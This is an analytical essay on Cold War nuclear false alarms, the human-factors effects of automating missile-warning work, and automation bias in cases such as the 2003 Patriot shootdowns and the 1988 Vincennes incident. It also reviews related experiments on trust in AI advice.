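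The model was only one cause of Soviet fears. The Soviet Union had few submarines at sea, no bombers ready for immediate take-off, and a command system that depended on a handful of ageing leaders. NATO was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Soviets thought these could reach Moscow with about eight minutes' warning, although the range the board gives for the missile is too short for that.

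In November 1983, NATO staff practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. According to the National Security Archive, the United States had earlier flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence. The Soviet military put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, recalled photographs of fully armed Soviet fighters on alert at an East German base, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. The American officers in charge did not raise their own alert level in response. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought they were right, but that they had acted on instinct because nobody had told them what the Soviet behaviour might mean.

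In 1984, US intelligence concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war and that their warnings were propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board disagreed in 1990, and Soviet documents in the National Security Archive's collection suggest that senior Soviet officials were afraid to varying degrees. The American analysts, working without a computer model, had settled on one explanation and explained away the facts that did not fit. The board wanted analysts to estimate how likely each plausible explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it.

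### Why people were able to overrule the machines

In 1979 and 1980, officers could recognize false warnings without relying on a hunch, mainly because they could compare NORAD's processed data with what the satellites and radars were showing. In that sense, they used one set of machines to overrule another. Direct links to the sensors let them see contradictions within a minute. VRYAN had no comparable check. Its thousands of inputs did not independently confirm one another, because the officers supplying them were collecting evidence for the same suspicion.

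Political context could help people judge a warning or mislead them. It made an attack seem unlikely in 1995 but more likely in 1983, when Petrov had to doubt the computer despite that context. The VRYAN model used political tension as evidence, so that tension could hardly be used to check the model's results.

Knowing that a system had faults made people more willing to question it. Petrov distrusted the satellites, and American officers dealt with doubtful signals every week. But familiarity can also make people complacent. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were not rare and that the "complacency about handling them" disturbed him.

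American procedures also gave officers options short of retaliating. They could hold a conference, or send bomber crews to their aircraft and call them back. These steps protected the bombers while officers checked the data, although a Soviet observer might have taken them for preparations to attack. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger".

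Officers sometimes held back when the rules called for them to pass a warning on. On 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar indicated with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom, who was on the conference call, wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started an emergency call to Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officers considered it and held off. The object turned out to be an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* recounts that Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. If the missile had been real and others had followed, the officers' caution would have used up much of the president's time to respond.

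### How much can near misses prove?

Brown concluded from these alarms that people reading the data would stop any computer error from leading to an irreversible act. Hart and Goldwater broadly agreed, writing that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war and that people had correctly judged what the electronic part of the system got wrong.

People had also helped cause the errors. Before November 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money. Engineers had chosen to test the lines with messages that looked like attack warnings. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, traced the recent failures to procedural errors and software design, and called those of November and June preventable. In 1995, the main failure was that officials did not pass on a message.

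A larger difficulty is that all of these alarms were false. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have had a perfect record, but would have been useless in a real attack. These cases show that people can reject false alarms, but they provide almost no evidence of how often people would miss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater raised this problem when they asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray, erroneous data. In June 1980, inconsistent displays were a good reason to suspect a fault, but a real attack could also coincide with a fault.

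Petrov's reasoning had a similar weakness. He was probably right that a deliberate American first strike would be large. But a rogue commander might have fired five missiles, or an attacker might have used a few to kill the leadership or blind the radars before the main strike. An officer who followed his rule, doubting small warnings and trusting large ones, would also have believed the false warning of November 1979, which showed an enormous attack.

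The five harmless endings also do not show that the risk was low. If each alarm had the same independent chance, *p*, of leading to nuclear war, the chance of surviving all five would be (1 − *p*)⁵. This stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 45 per cent, so the outcomes alone cannot rule out even a very high risk. The record is also subject to a selection effect. An all-out war might have left no historians to record it, so survivors would find no catastrophe in the record whether the risk had been large or small.

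The details of each case are better evidence of the risk than the number of cases. The American alarms ended before anyone called a missile attack conference, and several more people would have had to make mistakes before anyone fired, so a risk anywhere near 45 per cent is implausible for those cases. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that the remaining safeguards could have failed in worse circumstances, such as a period of high tension or a Soviet missile test at the same moment.

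The second possibility was plausible. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles for training in March 1980, and that the possible path of one reached the tip of Oregon. If the chip had failed that night, officers checking the sensors would have found real launches. They would probably still have noticed that the numbers did not match, but they would have lost their clearest reason to disbelieve the display.

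The list of known false alarms is incomplete. GAO later found that false events at NORAD had continued after the repairs. The public learned only in 2012 of another alarm in May 1980, a week before the chip's better-known failure. Far less information has come out of the Soviet and Russian archives.

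## How does an operator's job change when a machine does more of it?

The American officers who rejected the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 could look at the sensor data themselves, and they dealt with doubtful signals nearly every week. More automation could weaken both advantages. Officers have less reason to look at the data if software has already interpreted it, and good software leaves them fewer doubtful cases to learn from.

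### Four functions

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides an operator's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each function can have a different level of automation. In choosing what to do, for example, a machine at a low level offers a list of options. At a higher level it picks one and carries it out unless a person objects, and at the highest level it decides alone.

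The scheme assumes that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. Parasuraman and his co-authors would therefore judge a design first by how it affects the operator's mental workload, situational awareness, complacency and skills, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. In nuclear work, those consequences deserve at least as much weight as the effects on the operator.

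For a missile-warning officer, acquiring means collecting infrared and radar readings, and analysing means working out whether they show a missile and where it is going. Choosing means deciding what to report and whether to call a conference. Acting means sending the report. The officer's job could take at least three forms:

| Function | Reading raw data | Checking a classification | Approving a recommendation |
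|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | Sensors collect data, and the officer decides what to look at | Software collects and filters the data | Software collects and filters the data |
| Analysing | The officer interprets the signal | Software labels it a missile, and the officer checks | Software labels it a missile |
| Choosing | The officer decides what to report | The officer decides what to report | Software proposes a report, and the officer approves or refuses it |
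| Acting | The officer sends the report | The officer sends the report | Software sends the report after approval |

An officer who reads raw data knows how bright a heat source is, how long it has lasted and which sensors have been unreliable that week. They can explain their conclusion and say what would change it. But they work too slowly to keep up with hundreds of signals at once.

An officer who checks a machine's classification sees its answer, perhaps with a confidence score. They can still reach their own conclusion if the display lets them open the sensor data and they have time to examine it. They may not know why the software gave that answer, or which signals it had already filtered out.

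An officer who approves the software's recommendation to report an attack with high confidence may know nothing beyond the recommendation itself. The officer can approve it in seconds but needs a reason to refuse it, and finding one would mean going back through the classification and the sensor data. Blair's timeline allows about three minutes between the satellites' first detection and the warning teams' report.

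NORAD's officers, who still compare the sensors themselves, now work somewhere between reading and checking.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable, yet leave operators every task the designers cannot work out how to automate. Those tasks tend to be the hard ones, and operators no longer do the easy, everyday tasks that kept them in practice. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

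An operator's manual skills fade without practice, starting with finer points such as timing. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like a beginner. When operators have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal.

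Operators' knowledge also fades when a machine takes over their work, because people recall what they use often and learn how a system behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported concern that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. A warning centre could face the same problem. Officers who once read raw data would bring that experience to approving a machine's recommendations, so the new arrangement might work well until they retired.

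Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking people to monitor a machine that does the job better than they can. A computer may weigh more factors, and weigh them faster, than a person can follow, leaving the person able to judge only whether its answer looks acceptable. The Defense Innovation Unit's call for software that finds patterns beyond human analysis raises this problem, because an officer could not confirm such a pattern by looking at the same data.

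One remedy is to make the computer work in steps that a person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. But checking those steps still takes effort. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with computer help because they made the decisions themselves anyway and then also had to check the computer's work.

### Watching and taking over

Citing laboratory work from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, as in missile-warning centres, but nobody may notice when an alarm fails to sound. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. For warning officers, the limits of vigilance matter most when they could miss a real attack, and the Cold War false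 alarms provide almost no evidence about such misses.

People may also put less effort into nuclear decision tasks they share with a machine, as they sometimes do when working in groups. James Johnson gives this warning in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, based on general psychological research rather than observations of nuclear crews.

Experiments on transport have found related effects. In a ship simulator study by Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues, people at the helm were less aware of what was happening around them when they used the autopilot. A high workload also reduced their awareness, and the two effects added up. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that awareness fell when drivers using automation did other tasks. A warning officer might similarly lose track of what is happening if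 software freed them to do paperwork.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate link between situation awareness and performance, so less awareness does not always mean much worse performance.

An operator who takes over from a machine also needs time to work out what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An officer who has to take over from faulty warning software in the middle of an alarm would have a few minutes at most.

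Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within seconds, and that engineers should not build a process if they could not provide one and failure would be unacceptable. When failures unfold slightly more slowly, operators can gain time with well-practised responses. Commanders did this during the Cold War by sending bomber crews to their aircraft, because they could call the crews back, whereas they could not recall a launched missile.

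### Does more automation make failures worse?

Bainbridge's account predicts that more automation will improve ordinary performance but leave people worse off when the machine fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, rest their case for it on a meta-analysis that Onnasch led in 2014. ("DOA" means degree of automation.)

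The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. A design counted as more automated if the machine worked at a higher level within a function, or also took over a later function. Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated how closely the rankings matched. The result runs from −1, when more automation always went with a lower score, to +1, when it always went with a higher one. The averages were:

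- +0.51 for performance while the automation worked, across 16 experiments
- −0.34 for performance after it broke down and people took over, across nine
- −0.29 for awareness of the situation, across 11
- −0.24 for the workload that people reported, across 12, at the edge of statistical significance

Performance after a breakdown fell most sharply when automation moved from analysing to choosing. The average was −0.90, but this figure appears to rest on only two experiments. If it holds, it would suggest a large difference between checking a classification and approving a recommendation.

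Other experiments are less consistent about which function people should keep. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people recovered less well from a failure if the machine had been carrying out the task for them, but they had a lower workload and better situation awareness when the machine chose among the options. People and machines also did worse at generating options together than either did alone, so having software and staff draft strike options jointly may produce worse options.

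*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a simulated targeting task. Software found and identified targets, then either released the weapon itself or left the release to the pilot. Pilots who kept control of the release responded faster on a separate monitoring task. This supports keeping people active, but faster monitoring doesn't show that the pilots made better decisions about when to fire.

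Most participants in the meta-analysis were students, whereas nuclear officers are trained professionals. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant as they carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. The crews' awareness improved with more automation, and the experiment found no effect on their workload or on how well they handled failures.

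Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The failure was a valve in the simulated plant that did not close, while the support software kept working. On the awareness questionnaire, operators had to say which readings were important, but not what the readings were. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real effect. The operators also reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased.

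The objection about the valve matters most for missile warning. A plant fault while the software is working is like a real attack that the software reports correctly. The lumberjack effect is about failures of the software itself, which in a warning centre could mean a false alarm or a missed attack. Automation could help officers respond to a correctly reported attack and still make them worse at handling a software fault.

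The meta-analysis's figure for performance after a failure comes from complete breakdowns, in which people had to resume the task by hand. It also doesn't show how well people would perform if faulty warning software kept running and gave a convincing wrong answer.

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports an experiment on simulated air traffic control. Participants used software that detected conflicts between aircraft, and a simpler aid that highlighted aircraft. They were worse at catching a failure of the conflict software when the highlighting failed too, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. An officer in a nuclear warning centre might similarly rely on one program to filter signals and another to classify them. If the filter dropped an important signal, the officer would have little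 reason to question the classifier.

### What carries over to nuclear work

Warning officers get some practice from real events. States test missiles and launch satellites, so officers can often find out whether a heat source was a rocket. But they get no such feedback on whether they would recognise an attack, so experience on duty cannot correct a habit of dismissing genuine warnings if none ever arrives.

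False alarms also give operators practice, so better software would leave them with less. American officers held 147 calls about possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980. If software had screened out nine in ten, about 15 would have remained. Five crews sharing the shifts would have had about three each. Those calls would probably have been harder than average, since software removes the easy cases first.

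This is not enough to show that the software would make the country less safe. The expected number of mishandled alarms is the number of alarms multiplied by the chance of mishandling each one. With a tenth as many alarms, officers would have to become more than ten times as likely to mishandle each one for the total to rise. Software that missed real attacks would be a separate problem, which fewer false alarms could not offset.

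Automation can also free people to think. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots planned more during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was on, because they did not have to fly by hand. A warning officer who no longer had to track each object could spend the time calling sensor sites, but would still need to know enough about the sensors to ask useful questions.

Nuclear crews also train to follow procedures exactly, which helps when the procedures cover the situation. Bainbridge pointed out that no set of instructions covers everything, and called it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. In October 1979, when a radar indicated a missile heading for the sea off Oregon, officers had to decide whether to follow the rule that called for waking senior officials, and drills on the rule could not have taught them whether to break it in this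 case.

Missile crews have a different job, which is almost entirely to act on an order. Bainbridge remarked that if operators only pass instructions on, a computer might as well activate a more reliable device instead. By that standard a machine could replace the crew, but efficiency is only one reason for keeping people, and the crew is there partly to guard against an unauthorised launch.

A launch crew's value as a safeguard depends on what the crew checks. If software took over comparing the authentication codes and displayed only the result, the crew would still turn the keys but would no longer have independent evidence that the order was valid.

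### Can practice preserve the skill?

Defenders of automation can reply that armed forces already know how to maintain rarely used skills by running simulations, holding manual exercises and rotating people between supervising machines and doing the work themselves. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible.

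The type of simulator needed depends on the skill being taught. A simple one can teach how a system usually behaves, but people need an accurate one to learn fast reactions, and one that shows changes over time to learn to recognise developing faults. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general ways of solving problems rather than set responses. She argued for these remedies but did not test them.

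Nuclear commands could borrow methods from civil nuclear power to measure whether practice works. The NRC, which regulates American reactors, uses controlled experiments with licensed operators and a database of their performance in training scenarios. A nuclear command could keep similar records to check whether crews who rarely work by hand get slower or make more mistakes. The records would not preserve skills by themselves, but they would let the command detect a decline before an emergency.

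Some evidence supports moving tasks back and forth between people and machines as conditions change. In *Teaming with Technology*, Jessica Johnson combined experiments from 2000 to 2025 on systems that do this. The systems reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. However, the experiments concerned industrial work, and better performance under shared control does not prove that operators will retain a skill after years without using it.

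Unlike live duty, simulation lets trainers present warning officers with attacks and measure how many they miss, as well as how many false alarms they accept. Some exercises would need to combine an attack with a software fault, the case that Hart and Goldwater worried about. Others would need to contain no attack, or officers would learn to expect one in every exercise.

Even a varied exercise reflects what its designers think an attack looks like. Petrov doubted the 1983 warning partly because five missiles were too few to match his idea of a first strike. A training programme that always simulated hundreds of missiles would strengthen that expectation. Officers who know they are in an exercise may also find it easier to report an attack than they would if a real president were waiting for their report.

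*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea to training and procedures, which can also worsen the problems they are meant to reduce. The November 1979 alarm is an example from nuclear warning, though it came from a software test, not a training session. The realism that made the simulated attack useful also made it alarming to the officers who saw it on live screens.

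Separate equipment for exercises would reduce that danger, but it can be hard to fund, as NORAD found before the alarm. Bainbridge thought the most reliable automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. A command would have to justify that spending during years when the machines seemed to be working perfectly.

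## When do people trust a machine's warning too much or too little?

Even a well-practiced officer has to decide how much to trust an alarm, and that depends only partly on the machine's accuracy. Attacks are so rare that a system that detects nearly all of them can still be wrong nearly every time it raises the alarm.

### How much an alarm is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that on any given day the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, the system would on average face one attack and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. Someone who concludes from the 99 per cent figure that an alarm almost certainly means an attack has confused the share of attacks that cause alarms with the share of alarms that come from attacks.

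Bayes' rule, used earlier for an ambiguous heat signal, gives the same answer. This alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 (0.99 divided by 0.001). If a crisis has already raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 100, the alarm raises it to about 91 per cent.

| What the officers see | Chance of attack if it was 1 in 100,000 beforehand | Chance of attack if it was 1 in 100 beforehand |
|---|---|---|
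| One sensor raises the alarm | 1% | 91% |
| Two independent sensors raise it | 91% | 99.99% |
| Two sensors that share every fault raise it | 1% | 91% |
| One raises it, and an independent one stays silent | 0.01% | 9% |

A second sensor adds no information if it always gives the same result as the first, which could happen if one faulty program interpreted the data from both. Even a partial overlap in their false alarms makes the second alarm much weaker evidence of an attack. If a tenth of each sensor's false alarms had a shared cause, two alarms would mean about a 9 per cent chance of attack in the first column, rather than 91 per cent.

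The least certain number is the chance of an attack before any alarm sounds, because no government has a record of nuclear missile attacks to estimate it from. In a tense week, an officer could start from 1 in 1,000 without being obviously unreasonable, and a single alarm would raise that estimate to about 50 per cent.

The right response depends on the consequences of acting as well as on the resulting percentage. A 1 per cent chance of a nuclear attack is easily enough to justify phoning the sensor sites, but far too low to justify launching missiles that nobody can call back.

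### Two kinds of misplaced trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is in the current situation. In the example, an officer with calibrated trust would doubt the alarm on a quiet day but take the same alarm very seriously in a crisis.

Automation bias means following a machine when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Psychologists call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice although it is right or more reliable than the alternative. In a warning centre, either kind of misplaced trust could lead to a false alarm or a missed attack:

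| | An attack is under way | There is no attack |
|---|---|---|
| The machine reports an attack | An officer who dismisses the warning may be showing algorithm aversion | An officer who accepts it may be showing automation bias |
| The machine reports nothing | An officer who doesn't look any further may be showing automation bias | An officer who raises the alarm anyway may be showing algorithm aversion |

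The table uses "may" because a wrong decision does not prove that someone trusted the machine too much or too little. If each warning has a 91 per cent chance of being real, an officer who accepts them all will be wrong about one time in eleven, even though each decision was sensible. Showing bias requires evidence that the person believed the machine more than its reliability warranted. That is hard to establish after a single accident, as two well-known military mistakes illustrate.

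### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, uses software that tracks and classifies objects in the air and can manage much of an engagement automatically. Hawley (2007) reviewed its performance for the Army Research Laboratory in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired on nine ballistic missiles and, by mistake, on a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

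The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They used their "identification friend or foe" (IFF) system to send an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

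According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad. It covered the many types in use around the world, and a Tornado descending to land also fitted it. The aircraft's IFF had probably lost power without warning its crew. The Patriot battery could not use a second, unencrypted IFF mode because it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have made them doubt the classification.

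Getting no reply to the IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge was weak evidence that the target was a missile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would not have replied either. The check was also less independent than it seemed. Patriot's software treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the crew were partly confirming the classification with evidence that had helped produce it.

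Even more people misidentified the F/A-18 that was lost in April. The Washington Post (2004) reported that, according to US Central Command, operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken it for an Iraqi missile. If all three relied on the same way of classifying targets, their agreement was little better evidence than the judgement of one.

Hawley treats these cases as automation bias, but puts much of the blame on people other than the operators. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this, so they could not judge how far to trust the system. They practised set drills in a culture of reacting fast and trusting the system without question. The British inquiry also found that training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

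*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes an operator's own over-reliance on a machine from procedures that require operators to trust it more than its accuracy warrants. The operators who fired on the Tornado had followed their rules of engagement, so "bias" is arguably the wrong word for what happened. Teaching operators to be sceptical would do little good if the rules still required them to fire.

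The rules made sense for a large missile attack, when most objects approaching a battery would be hostile and delay could be fatal. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, wrote that Patriot's largely automatic operation would be needed "for heavy missile attacks", as MIT Technology Review reports. But Iraq fired few missiles, and coalition aircraft were constantly crossing the same sky. By Bayes' rule, an object that Patriot classified as hostile was therefore much less likely to be hostile than it would have been in a heavy attack.

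### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of trusting a machine too little. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew rejected that identification.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) does not support that version. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. People had to make that identification. Aegis provided accurate data, which showed the aircraft climbing steadily and sending an IFF code of the kind that airliners use. Military aircraft can send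 such codes too, so the code alone could not prove that the aircraft was civilian.

The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield also used by military aircraft. One operator's IFF readout briefly showed a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He announced an F-14, and most of the team accepted the identification. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because he had left the readout's range setting on the airfield while the airliner flew towards the ship.

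Another operator then kept reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own console must have shown it climbing. A Navy medical team suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts data that do not fit. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without looking at his own console, and later testified that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable.

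Aboard the *Vincennes*, one man trusted a misleading instrument reading too much, several others overlooked accurate readings, and the senior officers mainly trusted one another. The incident is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data.

His superiors disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last one might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings. All three were American officers judging an American ship, and they lacked the flight recorder and other evidence that Iran could have supplied. But the finding about altitude comes from the ship's data tapes, which contradicted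 the crew's reports.

The crew had good reasons to start with a higher estimate of the chance of an attack. Intelligence had warned of one around the Fourth of July, and Iran had just moved F-14s to that airfield. But they mistakenly let that expectation change how they read the altitude and then treated the altitude as fresh evidence of an attack, so they counted the same suspicion twice.

The equipment made that mistake easier to make. The captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time, so anyone checking it had to use a small console readout during a gun battle. One officer noticed the aircraft climbing, jumped up and told the captain it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

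Crew members aboard the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, judged the aircraft to be a civilian flight, and their captain decided it was no threat. Their task was easier because their ship was not in the gun battle and the airliner was not heading straight for them.

### What experiments have measured

Experiments can separate good judgement from luck better than accidents can, because researchers know the right answers and can control the advice people receive. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own country's or an adversary's from its tail, its wing tips and the taper of its wings.

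After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, some partly hidden. In most rounds, people then saw a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people with the most. The pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

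The upper end of the curve needs some caution because a high score on the index of AI background mostly identified people who had heard about AI, used it or written code. It was weaker evidence that they understood how AI fails. The survey's two knowledge questions made up one fifth of the index, and familiarity and experience made up the rest. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions correctly.

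Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They analyzed errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
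| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in which people switched to a wrong AI answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials coded as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second and third rows appear to describe the same mistake with different denominators. The percentages in the second row seem to be shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could have made this error. The third row comes from a statistical model of the trials with wrong advice, so it better shows how often bad advice misled people. On either measure, the cadets made the error less than half as often.

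Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets resist bad AI advice better than the public but are just as reluctant to take good advice. The second finding is doubtful. They write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but the analysis appears to include trials in which it agreed. Each person had five easy rounds, and about 45 per cent of all rounds had AI advice, so there should have been about 1,580 easy rounds with advice for the public and 520 for the cadets, whether or not the AI disagreed with them. The analysis contains nearly the same numbers of trials, 1,592 and 516.

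If those totals do cover every easy trial with AI advice, the coding has a serious flaw, because a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms. The size of the totals also suggests this flaw. If about half the advice was correct, the public's 718 "rejections" would be roughly 90 per cent of the trials with correct advice, and many of those people had probably been right from the start. The similar totals therefore don't show that the two groups were equally unwilling to take the AI's advice.

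The lower error rate among cadets is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft, while the civilians' practice score was close to what guessing would produce. The gap remained after the model adjusted for practice scores and AI background. AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens the case that knowing about AI protected the cadets, though the sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Military training, West Point's admissions or the effort people put into the survey might explain the gap.

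It is also hard to call either group well calibrated. The survey chose right and wrong advice at random, so the advice was right about half the time, which is no better than a coin toss when there are two possible answers. Someone who knew this would have ignored the adviser, and would then have been recorded as rejecting a lot of correct advice.

For nuclear warning, the experiment's largest gap is that it could not measure errors of omission, such as missing an aircraft because the software gave no warning. People always gave their own answer before seeing any advice. The results are therefore evidence about false alarms, not missed attacks. Also, the public was surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues think this matters little, since the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowing about AI.

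Nobody's life depended on the answers in these experiments. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people became warier of algorithms as the stakes rose, and other studies in which time pressure made them rely on machines more. A nuclear alarm would combine very high stakes with very little time. These experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger, so the 8 per cent error rate among cadets is not an estimate for officers in a warning centre.

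### Why reliable machines invite over-trust

People can become worse at catching a machine's mistakes as the machine improves, though they may make fewer mistakes in total. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more errors of automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A person who checks a good machine nearly always finds that it was right, so the effort seems wasted and the next check is easier to skip.

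The imaginary warning system from the start of this section shows how misleading that experience can be. It would be right on about 99.9 per cent of days, almost all of them days when nothing happened and it stayed silent. After many such days, an officer could reasonably come to believe that it is hardly ever wrong. But when it did raise an alarm, there would be only a 1 per cent chance that the alarm was real, assuming the lower starting estimate.

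Officers would be slow to correct this through experience, because the system would raise a false alarm about once every 2 years and 9 months. An officer on one of several crews could serve for many years without seeing one.

Frequent false alarms can instead lead officers to trust a machine too little and dismiss its warning of a real attack. Even one conspicuous failure can have this effect. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people lost trust in a normally very reliable system after it failed. Officers who had just experienced a false alarm might doubt the next warning more than they should.

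Skipping a check on a reliable machine can be reasonable rather than a bias, as with a spam filter, whose mistakes do little harm. But in nuclear warning, a single mistake could do enough harm to outweigh the effort saved by skipping decades of checks, so officers should keep checking long after it stops feeling worthwhile.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Governments are relying heavily on training. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI under which states should train personnel in what their systems can and cannot do, partly to reduce automation bias. The cadets' results are encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training was the cause. A better test would randomly assign similar officers to different courses and then give all of them some wrong advice.

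Patriot shows that the content of training matters as much as the amount. Its crews had completed their training, which had taught them, in part, to trust the system. Hawley reports that the Defense Science Board recommended exercises with "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". This makes sense, because drills in which the machine is always right teach people to expect that it always will be. But the board made this recommendation after an accident and gave no measurement of how many errors such exercises prevent.

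Some evidence also supports telling people how reliable a machine is. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, but this label made almost no difference to comparable civilians. The label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets gained nothing by relying on it. Outside an experiment, a test record should be informative, and people need to respond to it if their trust is to match the machine's reliability.

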